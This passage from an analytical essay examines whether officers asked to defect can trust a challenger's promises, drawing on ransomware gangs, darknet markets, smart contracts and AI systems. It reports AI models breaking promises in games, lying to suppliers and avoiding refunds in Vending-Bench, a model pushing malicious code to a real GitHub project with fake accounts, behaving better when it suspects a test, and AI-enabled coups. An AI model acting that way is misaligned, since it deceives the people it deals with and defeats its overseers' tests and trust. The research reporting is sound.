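In November 2025 the FSB said it had foiled another plan, in which Ukrainian and British intelligence offered Russian airmen $3 million and foreign citizenship to steal a MiG-31 fighter armed with a hypersonic missile. According to the FSB, the recruiters meant to send the aircraft towards a NATO base in Romania, where air defences would probably have shot it down.

Outsiders cannot confirm this account, but it would discourage pilots whether or not it was true. According to it, the FSB read such messages, colleagues had reported the approach, and the people offering millions intended to let the pilot die. Kuzminov's payment was the best available evidence against that last claim, but he had been dead for 21 months by then.

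AI has made it easier to impersonate the person making an offer. In June 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on Signal, a messaging app. A State Department cable described the attempt, which officials said had failed. The targets' staff could call Rubio's office to check whether a message was real. An Iranian colonel could not safely do that. He would have to treat a familiar voice as almost no evidence, so he would have reason to doubt even a real message from Rubio.

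Pahlavi tried to deal with impostors by telling officers to trust only the code in the television broadcast. This would help them avoid a false website, provided they saw the broadcast itself. It would not help them detect any government agents on his staff, or help his staff detect agents among the people registering.

The Israeli callers could better prove who they were, since they seemed to know about the morning's killings almost before anyone else. But knowing a general's private number proved little, because his own counterintelligence service would have had it too.

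### How incumbents use the doubt

One way governments make a distant offer look worse is to display people who refused it. When the pilot Villegas appeared on television, he signaled to other officers that the Venezuelan government had known about the approach and that he was still on its side. Whether he appeared willingly made little difference to them.

A government can also make such offers less believable by involving as many officers as possible in crimes that a successor could not forgive. Iranian forces killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. An Iranian official told Reuters that at least 5,000 people had died in the protests, while Pahlavi puts the number at 40,000. According to Hvylya, Ansari thinks the Guards doubt any amnesty because they know Iranians will struggle to forgive them. Even if Trump was sincere, the families of the dead had not promised the Guards anything.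 The self-enforcing amnesty that Morales Arilla proposes excludes people who ordered such killings, so a government that draws more officers into the killings leaves fewer whom its opponents can credibly pardon.

Shared guilt can also work against a ruler, since some officers leave before they can be ordered to shoot. Ansari's remark is a historian's judgement about what Guards think and is not based on asking them. It probably applies more to the units that fired than to radar technicians or naval engineers.

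Incumbents can hurt a defector through the people he leaves behind. *Spies among us* (McCabe and Fleischmann 2026) reports that Iranian intelligence uses relatives at home to pressure opposition activists in Germany. UN investigators found that Venezuelan security forces had detained relatives of soldiers they suspected of plotting. No Kum-sok, the pilot who landed near Seoul, later heard that North Korea had executed several of his comrades, including his closest friend. If officers expect to be punished for a colleague's defection, they have a reason to watch one another as well as to stay loyal themselves.

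Challengers threaten families too. The Israeli operative told the general that he, his wife and his child were in danger. That may have made the warning more frightening, but it was a poor way to persuade him that the same people would look after his family later.

Finally, a government can make it hard to leave. Mohammad Hossein Tajik commanded an Iranian cyberwarfare unit and claimed to have informed for the CIA. He was murdered while trying to flee to Turkey, according to an investigation by The Atlantic summarised in The Jerusalem Post. If he told the truth, the Americans got information from him that probably led to strikes on important targets, but he still had to find his own way to the border. Ukraine avoided part of this problem by moving Kuzminov's family first. Doing the same for a general in one of the Guards' closed compounds would be much harder, because the neighbours, the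 school and the hospital all belong to the Guards.

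## Can a stranger with no name or address be believed?

An Iranian colonel who heard an offer from Donald Trump or Reza Pahlavi knew whose promise it was, provided he could rule out an impostor. But some people deal with strangers they cannot identify, visit or sue. Victims of computer extortion pay gangs they know only by a brand name, and drug buyers send money to sellers with invented names. These trades do great harm, but they suggest that people can believe a stranger's promise as long as the stranger expects to keep trading and others can see any cheating.

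### Why a gang restores files

Ransomware scrambles a victim's files so that only the attackers can restore them, which they offer to do for a ransom. Once the victim has paid, the attackers gain nothing more from him by restoring the files. Restoring them also takes work, because somebody has to match the payment to the victim and guide him through the recovery.

Cartwright and Cartwright (2019), in *Ransomware and Reputation*, model a gang that attacks one victim after another. If victims cannot tell gangs apart, nothing this gang does will change what its next victim expects, so it never restores any files. Victims who understood this would never pay. But suppose every later victim will refuse to pay a gang that has once failed to restore files. The gang then gains by restoring them if

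q(r − c) × δ/(1 − δ) > c

Here r is the ransom, c is the cost of restoring the files, q is the chance that the next victim pays, and δ is the weight the gang gives to its next attack compared with this one. One can read δ as the gang's chance of still operating by then.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ransom is $500,000, restoring the files costs the gang $5,000, and one victim in four pays. The gang should restore the files if it thinks its chance of surviving until the next attack is above about 4%. It doesn't have to be honest, and it needs very little patience, because restoring the files costs so little compared with the next ransom.

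The result depends on how victims learn. In the same model, if victims judge a gang by a long record, the gang can cheat occasionally, because one failure among many hardly changes its reputation.

Surveys suggest that most ransomware victims who pay get something back. Hiscox's *Cyber-attacks leave SMEs with hefty fines and uncertain futures* (2025) reports on 5,750 small and medium-sized businesses. Of those that paid a ransom, 60% recovered all or part of their data, and 31% faced demands for more money. TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* describes a 2026 survey by the security company Proofpoint, in which 56% of those who paid regained access after one payment, 37% faced a second demand and 2% never regained access. Tarre's *Many ANZ ransomware victims still pay, study finds* (2026) reports that 36% of payers in Australia and New Zealand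 told the software company Commvault that payment had failed, either because they did not get their data back or because the attackers wanted more money.

Organisations that pay often recover only part of their data. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* cites a 2025 survey in which only 10% of those that paid recovered more than 90% of it. These figures come from an insurer and from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and the surveys asked different questions. Some of the failures also resulted from faulty software rather than dishonesty.

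### Promises nobody can check

Many gangs also steal a copy of the data and promise to delete it if the victim pays. A victim can check within minutes that a file has been restored, but can never confirm that a stranger has no copies left. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* (Cong, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a negotiation in which a victim asked for proof of deletion. The gang answered, "We have reputation and word", and offered a video, which could show it deleting one copy but not that it had no others.

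LockBit had a reputation of this kind. Criminals used its software to build more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024. That month, British police and their partners took over its systems and found data from victims who had paid, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. The agency later reported in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after payment, and that some of its file-recovery tools did not work.

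The same statement describes LockBit's behaviour after one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital in December 2022. LockBit apologised publicly and said it had given the hospital the recovery tool for free and expelled the attacker. In fact the attacker stayed and built 127 attacks. Outsiders could have found out whether the hospital got its files back, but they could not see LockBit's list of members.

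Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recalls that, before the police operation, many professional advisers told victims that LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its promises. They were right about the incentive, but LockBit's income depended on appearing reliable, and it could keep a hidden copy of the stolen data without spoiling that appearance. Only the police seizure of the gang's servers showed that the advice was wrong.

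The surveys do not directly compare promises that a victim can check with promises to refrain for ever, but they suggest that gangs keep the first kind more often. In Proofpoint's survey, very few payers permanently lost access to their data, while more than a third received a second demand, although some of those demands may have come from gangs that held back the files until the victim paid again. Of the Irish firms that paid to stop publication of their data, 29% said it leaked anyway (TechCentral.ie's *Paying off cyber criminals no guarantee stolen data won't be published* (2025)), and others may have had leaks they did not notice.

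Victims have become warier. In June 2026 thieves took customer records from the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid them to delete the data, but another criminal group turned out to have samples of it. The share of Coveware's clients who paid when threatened only with the release of stolen data fell to 15% that quarter, a historic low.

A defector can check whether the winner has kept a promise to send him money or move his children to another country. But the winner must keep a promise not to prosecute, expose or kill him for as long as the defector lives. If the winner breaks that promise, the defector may not find out until it is too late to warn anyone else.

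### Ratings and escrow

Online drug markets let buyers rate sellers publicly, as on ordinary shopping sites. *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that sellers with better ratings in one such market charged more and sold their goods faster, although buyers did not know who the sellers were and could not sue them.

*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) uses the sudden closure of a darknet market to estimate the value of a seller's reputation. In 2014 and early 2015, two such markets, Agora and Evolution, handled more than 90% of the trade. When Evolution vanished in March 2015, many of its sellers moved to Agora and had to start again without a rating. The researchers recognised them by the public encryption keys they used for messages. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9% on average and recovered after about three months, which is how long a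 new seller typically needed to earn a high rating. The loss came to about $4,800 in revenue per seller.

That sum also roughly measures how much dishonesty a rating can prevent. A seller can abandon his name and return under another, so a single fraud worth much more than $4,800 might be profitable. The rewards in offers to officers are often hundreds of times larger.

Other evidence on ratings is mixed. Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*, cite a review in which about 41% of studies found that a good reputation had no effect on prices or lowered them. Their own data, from 10,465 exchanges, show that ratings mattered more for drugs such as heroin, whose quality a buyer cannot judge in advance, than for branded prescription pills. High scores can also mislead. *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012) found that 97.8% of ratings on Silk Road, the first large market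 of this kind, were positive. But people rate generously online, and the paper suggests that most frauds probably took place in private deals that left no rating.

Many markets also offered escrow, holding the buyer's money until he confirmed that the goods had arrived. Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023), in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs*, studied 466,714 transactions on AlphaBay, another large market. They compared offers that the same seller had posted at about the same time and found that those with escrow had about five fewer sales per offer. Buyers seem to have thought escrow unnecessary when they already trusted a seller.

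However, escrow increased sales for purchases above about $1,100. Andrei and colleagues explain that a seller can gain more from one large fraud than he loses from a bad review and a forfeited $300 deposit. So even in a market built on reputation, buyers wanted stronger protection for large purchases.

### The last period

Escrow protects a buyer from the seller, but both of them have to trust the market's operator. The operators of Evolution, one such market, had a reputation for stability and professionalism. In mid-March 2015 they carried out what is called an exit scam. They stopped users from withdrawing money and blamed technical difficulties. Traders took two or three days to suspect a fraud, and within a week the site was gone, along with about $34 million in bitcoin.

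All reputations have a weakness that economists call the last-period problem. A good reputation keeps someone honest only while the future trade it will bring is worth more than he could gain by cheating now. Suppose Evolution's operators earned $300,000 a week in fees (an invented figure). At that rate, they would have needed more than two years to earn $34 million honestly. If they expected the police to close the site within a year, staying honest would have earned them less than $16 million.

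The reputation of Evolution's operators made the theft larger, because people leave more money with an operator they trust. Users also could not have predicted the theft from Evolution's record, because an operator who plans to steal has every reason to behave perfectly until then.

Agora faced its own last period five months later, when its operators closed it because of security concerns. They announced the closure beforehand, and according to *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), users got their money back. The operators may have been honest, or afraid of angry customers, or hoping to trade again under the same name. The last-period problem creates a temptation to cheat that some people resist, but Agora's users could not have known beforehand that its operators would resist it.

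### What automatic payment can secure

An automatic payment contract removes the need for an operator, who could steal the deposit. It is a program on a shared record that many computers maintain. The payer locks money into the program, which releases it when a stated condition is met. Until then, neither side can take the money unless the terms allow it, so the payer cannot change his mind.

The program can act only on conditions a machine can check, such as whether a date has passed, another payment has arrived or a file matches a description fixed in advance. It cannot check whether a colonel kept his battalion in barracks, so someone has to report that, and both sides must trust that person.

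People dispute even public facts. In 2025 gamblers on Polymarket bet heavily on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which many news organisations called a suit. The holders of a digital token, who settled such disputes by vote, decided that he had not worn one. People who disagreed about a suit they could see in photographs would be unlikely to agree about which officer's inaction had brought down a government.

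The program may also contain mistakes. In 2016 somebody exploited an error in the DAO, an investment fund that ran on such a contract, and took digital currency worth about $50 million. Most of the network's users then adopted an altered version of the shared record that gave the money back. This was probably fair to the investors, but it also showed that enough people acting together can undo an "automatic" payment.

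Money is only part of what a defector needs. A program cannot drive him to the border, sign a pardon, appoint him to a ministry or guard his daughter's school. People have to do these things, in some cases for years.

The worked example of an officer's decision shows how much this leaves out. The officer who thought the challenger equally likely to cheat or pay would change sides if its chance of winning was above 0.74. A contract certain to pay him his 100 if the challenger won, even if the challenger then mistreated him, would lower that threshold to 0.64. A safe way out, which no program can supply, lowered it to 0.51.

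A challenger could try to back a promise of protection with money by locking up a bond that would go to the officer's family if the new government arrested him. Like any collateral, the bond would protect him only if the government valued the money more than his arrest, and a government that has just gained control of a treasury might not. The bond would also have to stay locked for the rest of his life, and somebody would have to report any arrest truthfully.

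### One large trade

The criminal markets show that strangers can trust one another without names, courts or meetings. But a drug buyer can start with a small order and, if he loses it, try another seller. The average offer in the AlphaBay data was worth about $940. An officer usually cannot test a defection first or reverse it, and if he is betrayed and imprisoned, he cannot warn others.

The challenger also needs fewer further defectors as it approaches victory, so it has less to lose by cheating. Suppose it owes an officer $1 million, and each further defector would be worth $3 million more to it than he costs. If it cheats this officer, everyone will hear of it and nobody else will defect. The table shows how much its reputation is worth, depending on the chance, after each defection, that it will need another.

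| Chance that it will need another defector | Expected number still to come | Value of its good name |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | $27 million |
| 50% | 1 | $3 million |
| 25% | 0.33 | $1 million |
| 10% | 0.11 | $0.33 million |

Early in the struggle, the challenger would be foolish not to pay. Once the chance of another round falls below 25%, it gains by cheating. Victory may be the last round, as the closing week was for the darknet market Evolution. The exception is a challenger that expects new rivals or, like an intelligence agency, keeps recruiting.

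The officer whose act wins the war is in the weakest position, because the challenger will need few other defectors after him. If the challenger is anonymous, the officer also may not know who has won, and so whom to accuse if the money does not come.

Trading in small steps, as Schelling suggests, can work even with an unknown buyer. If an official sells documents one at a time, the buyer has a reason to pay as long as it wants the next one. But this gives the buyer no reason to protect him if the incumbent catches him, since by then he has nothing left to sell.

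## Would an AI system's own promise be believed?

Traders on darknet markets hid their identities, but the person who made a promise was usually the one who would later keep or break it. An AI system that made its own offers to officers, with no human behind it, might lack even that continuity. Nobody has reported such an offer. The evidence on whether officers could believe one comes from whether AI models keep their word in games and simulated businesses, how one model treated a stranger on the real internet, and how people respond to artificial partners.

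### Who would owe the officer anything?

An AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce text and actions. Whoever holds the file can run thousands of copies of the model at once, retrain it, replace it or switch it off. Each running copy works from the text it has been given. If one copy promises a colonel safety, the other copies will have no record of the promise unless someone includes it in the text they are given.

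Whoever controls those notes can also change them. In 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, rewrote the summary a model was using to continue a long task, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. They weren't studying promises, but someone could use the same method to delete one.

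It is also unclear what "I" means when a model says "I will protect you." *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes five possible answers and uses them to train models. Each answer would make someone different responsible for a promise to an officer.

| What "I" refers to | Who owes the officer | What could end the promise |
|---|---|---|
| **This running copy** | Only the copy he dealt with | The end of its task |
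| **The weights** | Every copy with the same weights | Retraining |
| **The model family** | Later versions too | A later version that does not accept the debt |
| **A goal** | Any system that pursues the goal | Paying him no longer serves the goal |
| **A set of preferences** | Any system that shares them | The preferences change |

The officer would prefer the third answer but could not rely on it, because if a developer can train a model to regard its successors as itself, someone can later train it not to.

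Human organisations have a version of this problem, as Iraq's officers learned in 2003. But a company still owes its debts after its managers leave, because courts will make it pay. An AI system has no legal standing today that would let a court hold it to its promises in this way. Its developer might also regain control of it or shut it down, and the developer would have promised the officer nothing.

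New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic released three models in about two months in the middle of 2026. Suppose an AI challenger replaced itself six times a year, and each new version had a 99% chance of honouring its predecessor's promises. A promise to pay within a year would have a 94% chance of being kept, while a promise to protect the officer for 20 years would have a 30% chance.

Copying has one advantage for the officer. Copies of a model start with the same dispositions, so how one copy has treated people is some evidence of how another will treat him in a similar situation. Clerks in the same ministry, by contrast, may differ completely in honesty. A model also need not grow old and die, as a human ruler must.

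### A record made while weak

No AI system has governed a country, so none has a record of how it treats people it no longer needs. But an AI system could build a long record of keeping smaller promises, because it can deal with thousands of people at once.

The value of that record depends on how a dishonest system would behave while it was weak. Suppose an officer thinks an AI challenger is equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic, and that an opportunistic one would keep 99% of its promises while it is weak. If he sees it keep 100 promises in a row, his confidence that it is reliable rises from 50% to 73%. After 500, it is above 99%. But if an opportunistic system would keep every promise until it won, his confidence stays at 50% no matter how many kept promises he sees.

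After victory, the cost of paying a defector might be trivial to an AI system that controlled a national treasury. Ransomware gangs usually restore files for victims who pay, partly because doing so takes little effort, and an AI challenger might pay its defectors for the same reason.

An AI challenger might also have nothing to fear from cheating the officers who helped it. In Myerson's model, rulers pay their captains because they expect to need them again. An AI that still needed people to guard its data centres and run its power stations would have a reason to treat them well, but one whose machines could do that work would not. Before the AI had won, an officer would have to judge which kind he was helping.

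### Promises in games

Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy in 2022, is the best-known early example of an AI system that made promises. Meta trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves. But in one game, playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack through the North Sea and then told England it would defend England there.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine general language models in six classic games. They told each model what it and the other players had each publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

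The models broke their word in 72.9% of cases where they could gain by it without harming the group, and in 38.4% of cases where their gain would come at the group's expense. The second case is more like a winner cheating a defector, but we can't infer from either rate how often a real AI challenger would cheat.

The researchers also had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In most cases the reasoning showed little or no recognition that a promise was being broken. An AI system might therefore break its promise to an officer who had looked for signs of a plan to cheat him and found none.

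These results are limited evidence, for two reasons. The researchers assigned the promises, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen. They also told the models to maximise their own payout, so a model that put honesty first would have been ignoring that instruction.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed the first difficulty by letting models make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Models broke their announcements between 0% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the model and the game.

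Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word every time in a game called Weakest Link, where each player chooses how much effort to make and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort. Once the others expect a player to work hard, working hard is her best choice, so Farrell and Rabin would call her announcement that she will work hard self-committing.

In the Diner's Dilemma, a group agrees to split a restaurant bill, and each diner does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order. A promise to order the cheap dish is therefore like a winner's promise to pay a defector, because whoever makes it gains by breaking it. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time, promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, broke its word about as often, but it said it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone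 better off, so frequent broken promises don't always mean frequent betrayal.

Repetition made some models more honest. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude player went against what it had announced in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. An official who sells documents one at a time might benefit from this kind of learning, but an officer who defects once is like someone who plays only the first round.

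When models broke a promise, they had often written the breach into their private plan beforehand. In the games with the most broken promises, this was true of more than 90% of breaches. The plan is only text the model produced, though, and may not reveal what caused its choice.

Models can also mislead people without making a false promise. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) studied 1,100 games of Among Us, in which some players are secretly impostors. The models mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and this rarely helped them win. An officer should therefore check how precisely an offer is worded, because a promise of "safety" could let the winner decide what safety means.

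In other experiments, models have been generous even when it left them worse off. In a trust game, one player sends points to another, who can return some or keep them all. If they play only once, the second player gains nothing by returning any, just as a winner gains nothing by repaying a defector. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that language models returned between 23% and 32%, compared with 17% for people. This is encouraging, but points in a game are worth little to a model, so the result doesn't show what a model would do with something as valuable as control of a ministry.

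### A simulated shop

In Vending-Bench 2, a test built by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to TechFeed, the model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers. Its score is the money it has at the end.

Claude Opus 4.6 promised customers refunds and then did not send the money. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and noted that it had saved hundreds of dollars, according to the website Claude World. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought only from that company, and got a 40% price cut. Futurism adds that the model sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

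Its successors did not all behave the same way. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models, and showed none of their deception. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive negotiation had returned in Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which had told a supplier about a rival's lower offer that did not exist. Anyone who trusted Opus 4.8 would have been wrong to extend that trust to the next model from the same developer.

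Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors, so its honesty may have cost it money. But it did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2 as well, a separate test, which suggests that honesty was not the only reason it earned less.

In July, Andon Labs put Opus 5 in competition with models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Over all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT broke two and Moonshot's Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It still finished behind GPT-5.6 Sol in the round that TechFeed describes, with about $7,000 to GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400.

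Some of these truces were agreements to fix prices, so customers may have gained when a model broke them. But an officer's agreement with a challenger would be much like these truces, since it would also be secret and illegal, and he could not sue to enforce it. TechRepublic suggests that a model may learn to ignore complaints if it has a hard financial target and complaining changes nothing. Myerson's captains also risk having their complaints ignored when they serve a leader without a court.

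The same week, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 found "no new concerning alignment properties" in the model. Both findings can be accurate, because a model's honesty depends on the situation, as the games also showed. A clean result on one set of tests is therefore weak evidence about situations they left out, and no test has included victory over a government.

Some researchers doubt that staged tests reveal much. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report that found many studies of AI deception relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and exaggerated their results. Researchers who defend the tests reply that they show what a model can do, even if they do not prove that it will do it elsewhere. The criticism weakens any claim that AI systems are generally treacherous, but it does less to reassure an officer, who needs a reason to believe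 that the particular system making the promise will not betray him.

### A real software maintainer

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 deceived someone outside a simulation while the UK's AISI was testing its hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

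Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes the most serious run. After its first attempts failed, the model noticed that a machine in the simulated network regularly connected to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It wrongly concluded that a stranger's project there belonged to its target, and submitted malicious code to it. When the project's maintainer refused the code, the model created fake accounts that posed as real people and vouched for the code. The maintainer refused again, and the run ended when time ran out. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

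Mythos 5 had made no promise to the maintainer, but the follow-up experiments bear on whether an officer could rely on what a model tells him. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It frequently justified attacking by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

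An officer could likewise ask an AI challenger whether it would ever abandon him and get an answer that had little influence on what it did later. He would also have to worry that the AI, once it had won, might reason its way out of its promise, for example by deciding that he had acted too late to earn his reward. A winner looking for a way out can usually find such a reason. Human rulers do this too, but the experiments suggest that an AI system could do it without any plan to cheat.

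Anthropic replayed the incident from a point just before the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 went ahead in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. When researchers added a warning about harm to real people to Mythos 5's notes before the attack, it went ahead in 13%. Once an attack had begun, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers showed it clear evidence that the developers were real.

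AISI, by contrast, found that telling the model its target was real did not lower the attack rate. The two teams used different methods, and the timing or wording of the warnings may explain the difference. If timing matters, a defector's appeal for mercy would work best before the winner began to act against him, when the defector might not yet know he was in danger.

Anthropic stressed that Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task throughout and had no goals of its own. That helps explain what went wrong, but it would not protect an officer who got in the way of a task. When Anthropic reviewed other incidents, it found two recurring faults: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

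Newer models behaved better in the recreated incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good record is weak evidence of what it would do after a victory, when nobody would be left to test it. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, and AISI cautions that the same faults might not appear in other settings.

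### Do people trust artificial partners?

An officer's estimate of *k* might differ from what this evidence supports. Researchers who study trust therefore look at what people risk as well as what they say. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes trust in an AI system as voluntarily taking a risk based on beliefs about how the system will behave.

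People often trust machines about as much as they trust one another, as measured by how much they invest in trust games. Eric Schniter and colleagues compared games with human and robot partners in *Trust in humans and robots* (2020) and found that people invested similar amounts in both, though their social emotions differed.

Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in nine experiments (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021) that participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but were less willing to cooperate in return and took advantage of it more often. This would be a problem for an AI challenger that paid officers in advance, because an officer who would be ashamed to take a person's money and do nothing might not be ashamed to do the same to an AI.

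Whether people cooperate also depends on whether they think their partner is a person or a program. In a 2019 study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told some participants truthfully which one they were playing and misled others. The programs were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing a program. Many rounds with a cooperative program did not remove this bias against programs.

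An AI challenger might therefore do better by posing as a human, perhaps with an imitated voice. But an officer who discovered the deception would have good reason to doubt everything else it had told him. An AI that admitted what it was would get less cooperation at first, and its good conduct might not make up the difference.

These participants were risking small sums or points. Someone who would trust a program with ten dollars may not trust it with his children's lives. But an officer who had seen human leaders cheat their helpers might prefer a machine. The experiments do not show which reaction would be more common among people with so much to lose.

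### Could persuasion replace a guarantee?

Perhaps a persuasive enough AI system would not need a court, a hostage or a record to back its promise. It would only have to convince the officer that it would win and then look after him.

AI systems can already change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, measuring how far they agreed with political statements before and after a conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points out of 100 further than reading a 200-word message it had written, or 41% more. With GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that a conversation moved opinion by about 10 points in total. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

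Ten points is a large effect for one conversation, but other comparisons are less striking. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 5,267 people and found no consistent evidence that it was more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video. Newer models may well be more persuasive.

Both studies measured opinions that people could express without risk to themselves. A participant who moves ten points towards supporting a higher minimum wage does not lose his job or passport if he is wrong. Neither study measured whether people would believe an AI system's promise about its own future conduct.

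In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after talking with AI models. They recruited 14,779 UK adults, and the models tried to persuade them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those in earlier studies of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing.

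The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so an AI system's effect on opinion is a poor guide to its effect on action. The increase in petition signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An AI challenger might similarly find it easier to move a colonel who already wanted to leave than to convert one who believed in the government. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that signing a petition takes little effort. They also note that they paid people to take part, whereas an officer can block the number, as Bitner Villegas did.

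The worked example of an officer's decision illustrates what persuasion could do. Suppose an officer puts the challenger's chance of winning, *p*, at 0.60 and *k* at 0.50. He stays loyal, because he needs *p* to be above 0.74. If an AI system persuades him to raise both estimates by 10 points, *p* reaches 0.70, but he now needs 0.71, so he still stays. If it persuades him to raise both by 20 points, *p* reaches 0.80, he needs only 0.68, and he switches. An officer who began with *p* at 0.30 would stay loyal in both cases. The studies measured agreement with policies rather than estimates of probability, so they can't show which increase is realistic.

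A persuader that knew the officer well might do much better than these experiments suggest. It could know about his debts, his sick child, the promotion he did not get and the friend he trusts most, and it could learn from his replies over months of conversation. The officer might come to believe the promise completely even though nothing secured it, as the victims of swindlers do.

There is some evidence against this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little, and that the models' training and instructions mattered more. But the models had only basic information about the participants and a few minutes with each, so the finding may not apply to a system that has talked privately with a man for months and knows his history.

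Persuasion would probably work better on *p* than on *k*, because a belief about who will win can be self-fulfilling, as with the ten commanders. An officer's belief that he will be paid does not make the winner pay him. If the system persuaded him that he would be paid, it would gain a defector without making him any safer.

An officer who knew how persuasive the system was would also have reason to distrust his own confidence. If it can convince nine people in ten whether or not it intends to pay them, he can't infer its intentions from being convinced. He might refuse to talk to it, or wait a week and ask someone he trusts. The incumbent could warn its officers about such conversations and use its own persuasive AI system to keep them loyal.

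Better evidence would come from experiments in which people could lose something that mattered to them. Researchers could have an AI system ask participants to hand over a substantial part of their earnings in return for a later payment, with escrow for some and only the system's word for others. If participants risked almost as much without escrow after a long conversation, persuasion would be substituting for a guarantee. Varying how much the system knew about each person would test the argument about intimate knowledge, and a week's delay before the decision would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers could also ask participants to estimate *p* and *k*, and repeat the experiment after some of them had seen the system break its word.

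## Does relying on AI make a human challenger's promises more believable?

A president, general or company chief who relies on AI avoids some of the doubts that surround an AI system making offers by itself, because an officer can learn who the leader is, what he owns and how he treated earlier allies. But an AI-backed challenger, one whose power rests mainly on AI systems it controls, has less reason to keep its promises to the people it is asking for help if the systems that make its victory more likely can also do their work.

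Such a challenger may already hold office. A president who tries to rule without the courts and the legislature is challenging the constitutional government, although he heads part of it. Political scientists call this an executive coup, and an official who helps him is a defector even if he stays in the same job.

### Coups without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the observation that rulers have long needed soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, which limits their power because any of these people may refuse. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely even attempt a coup, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

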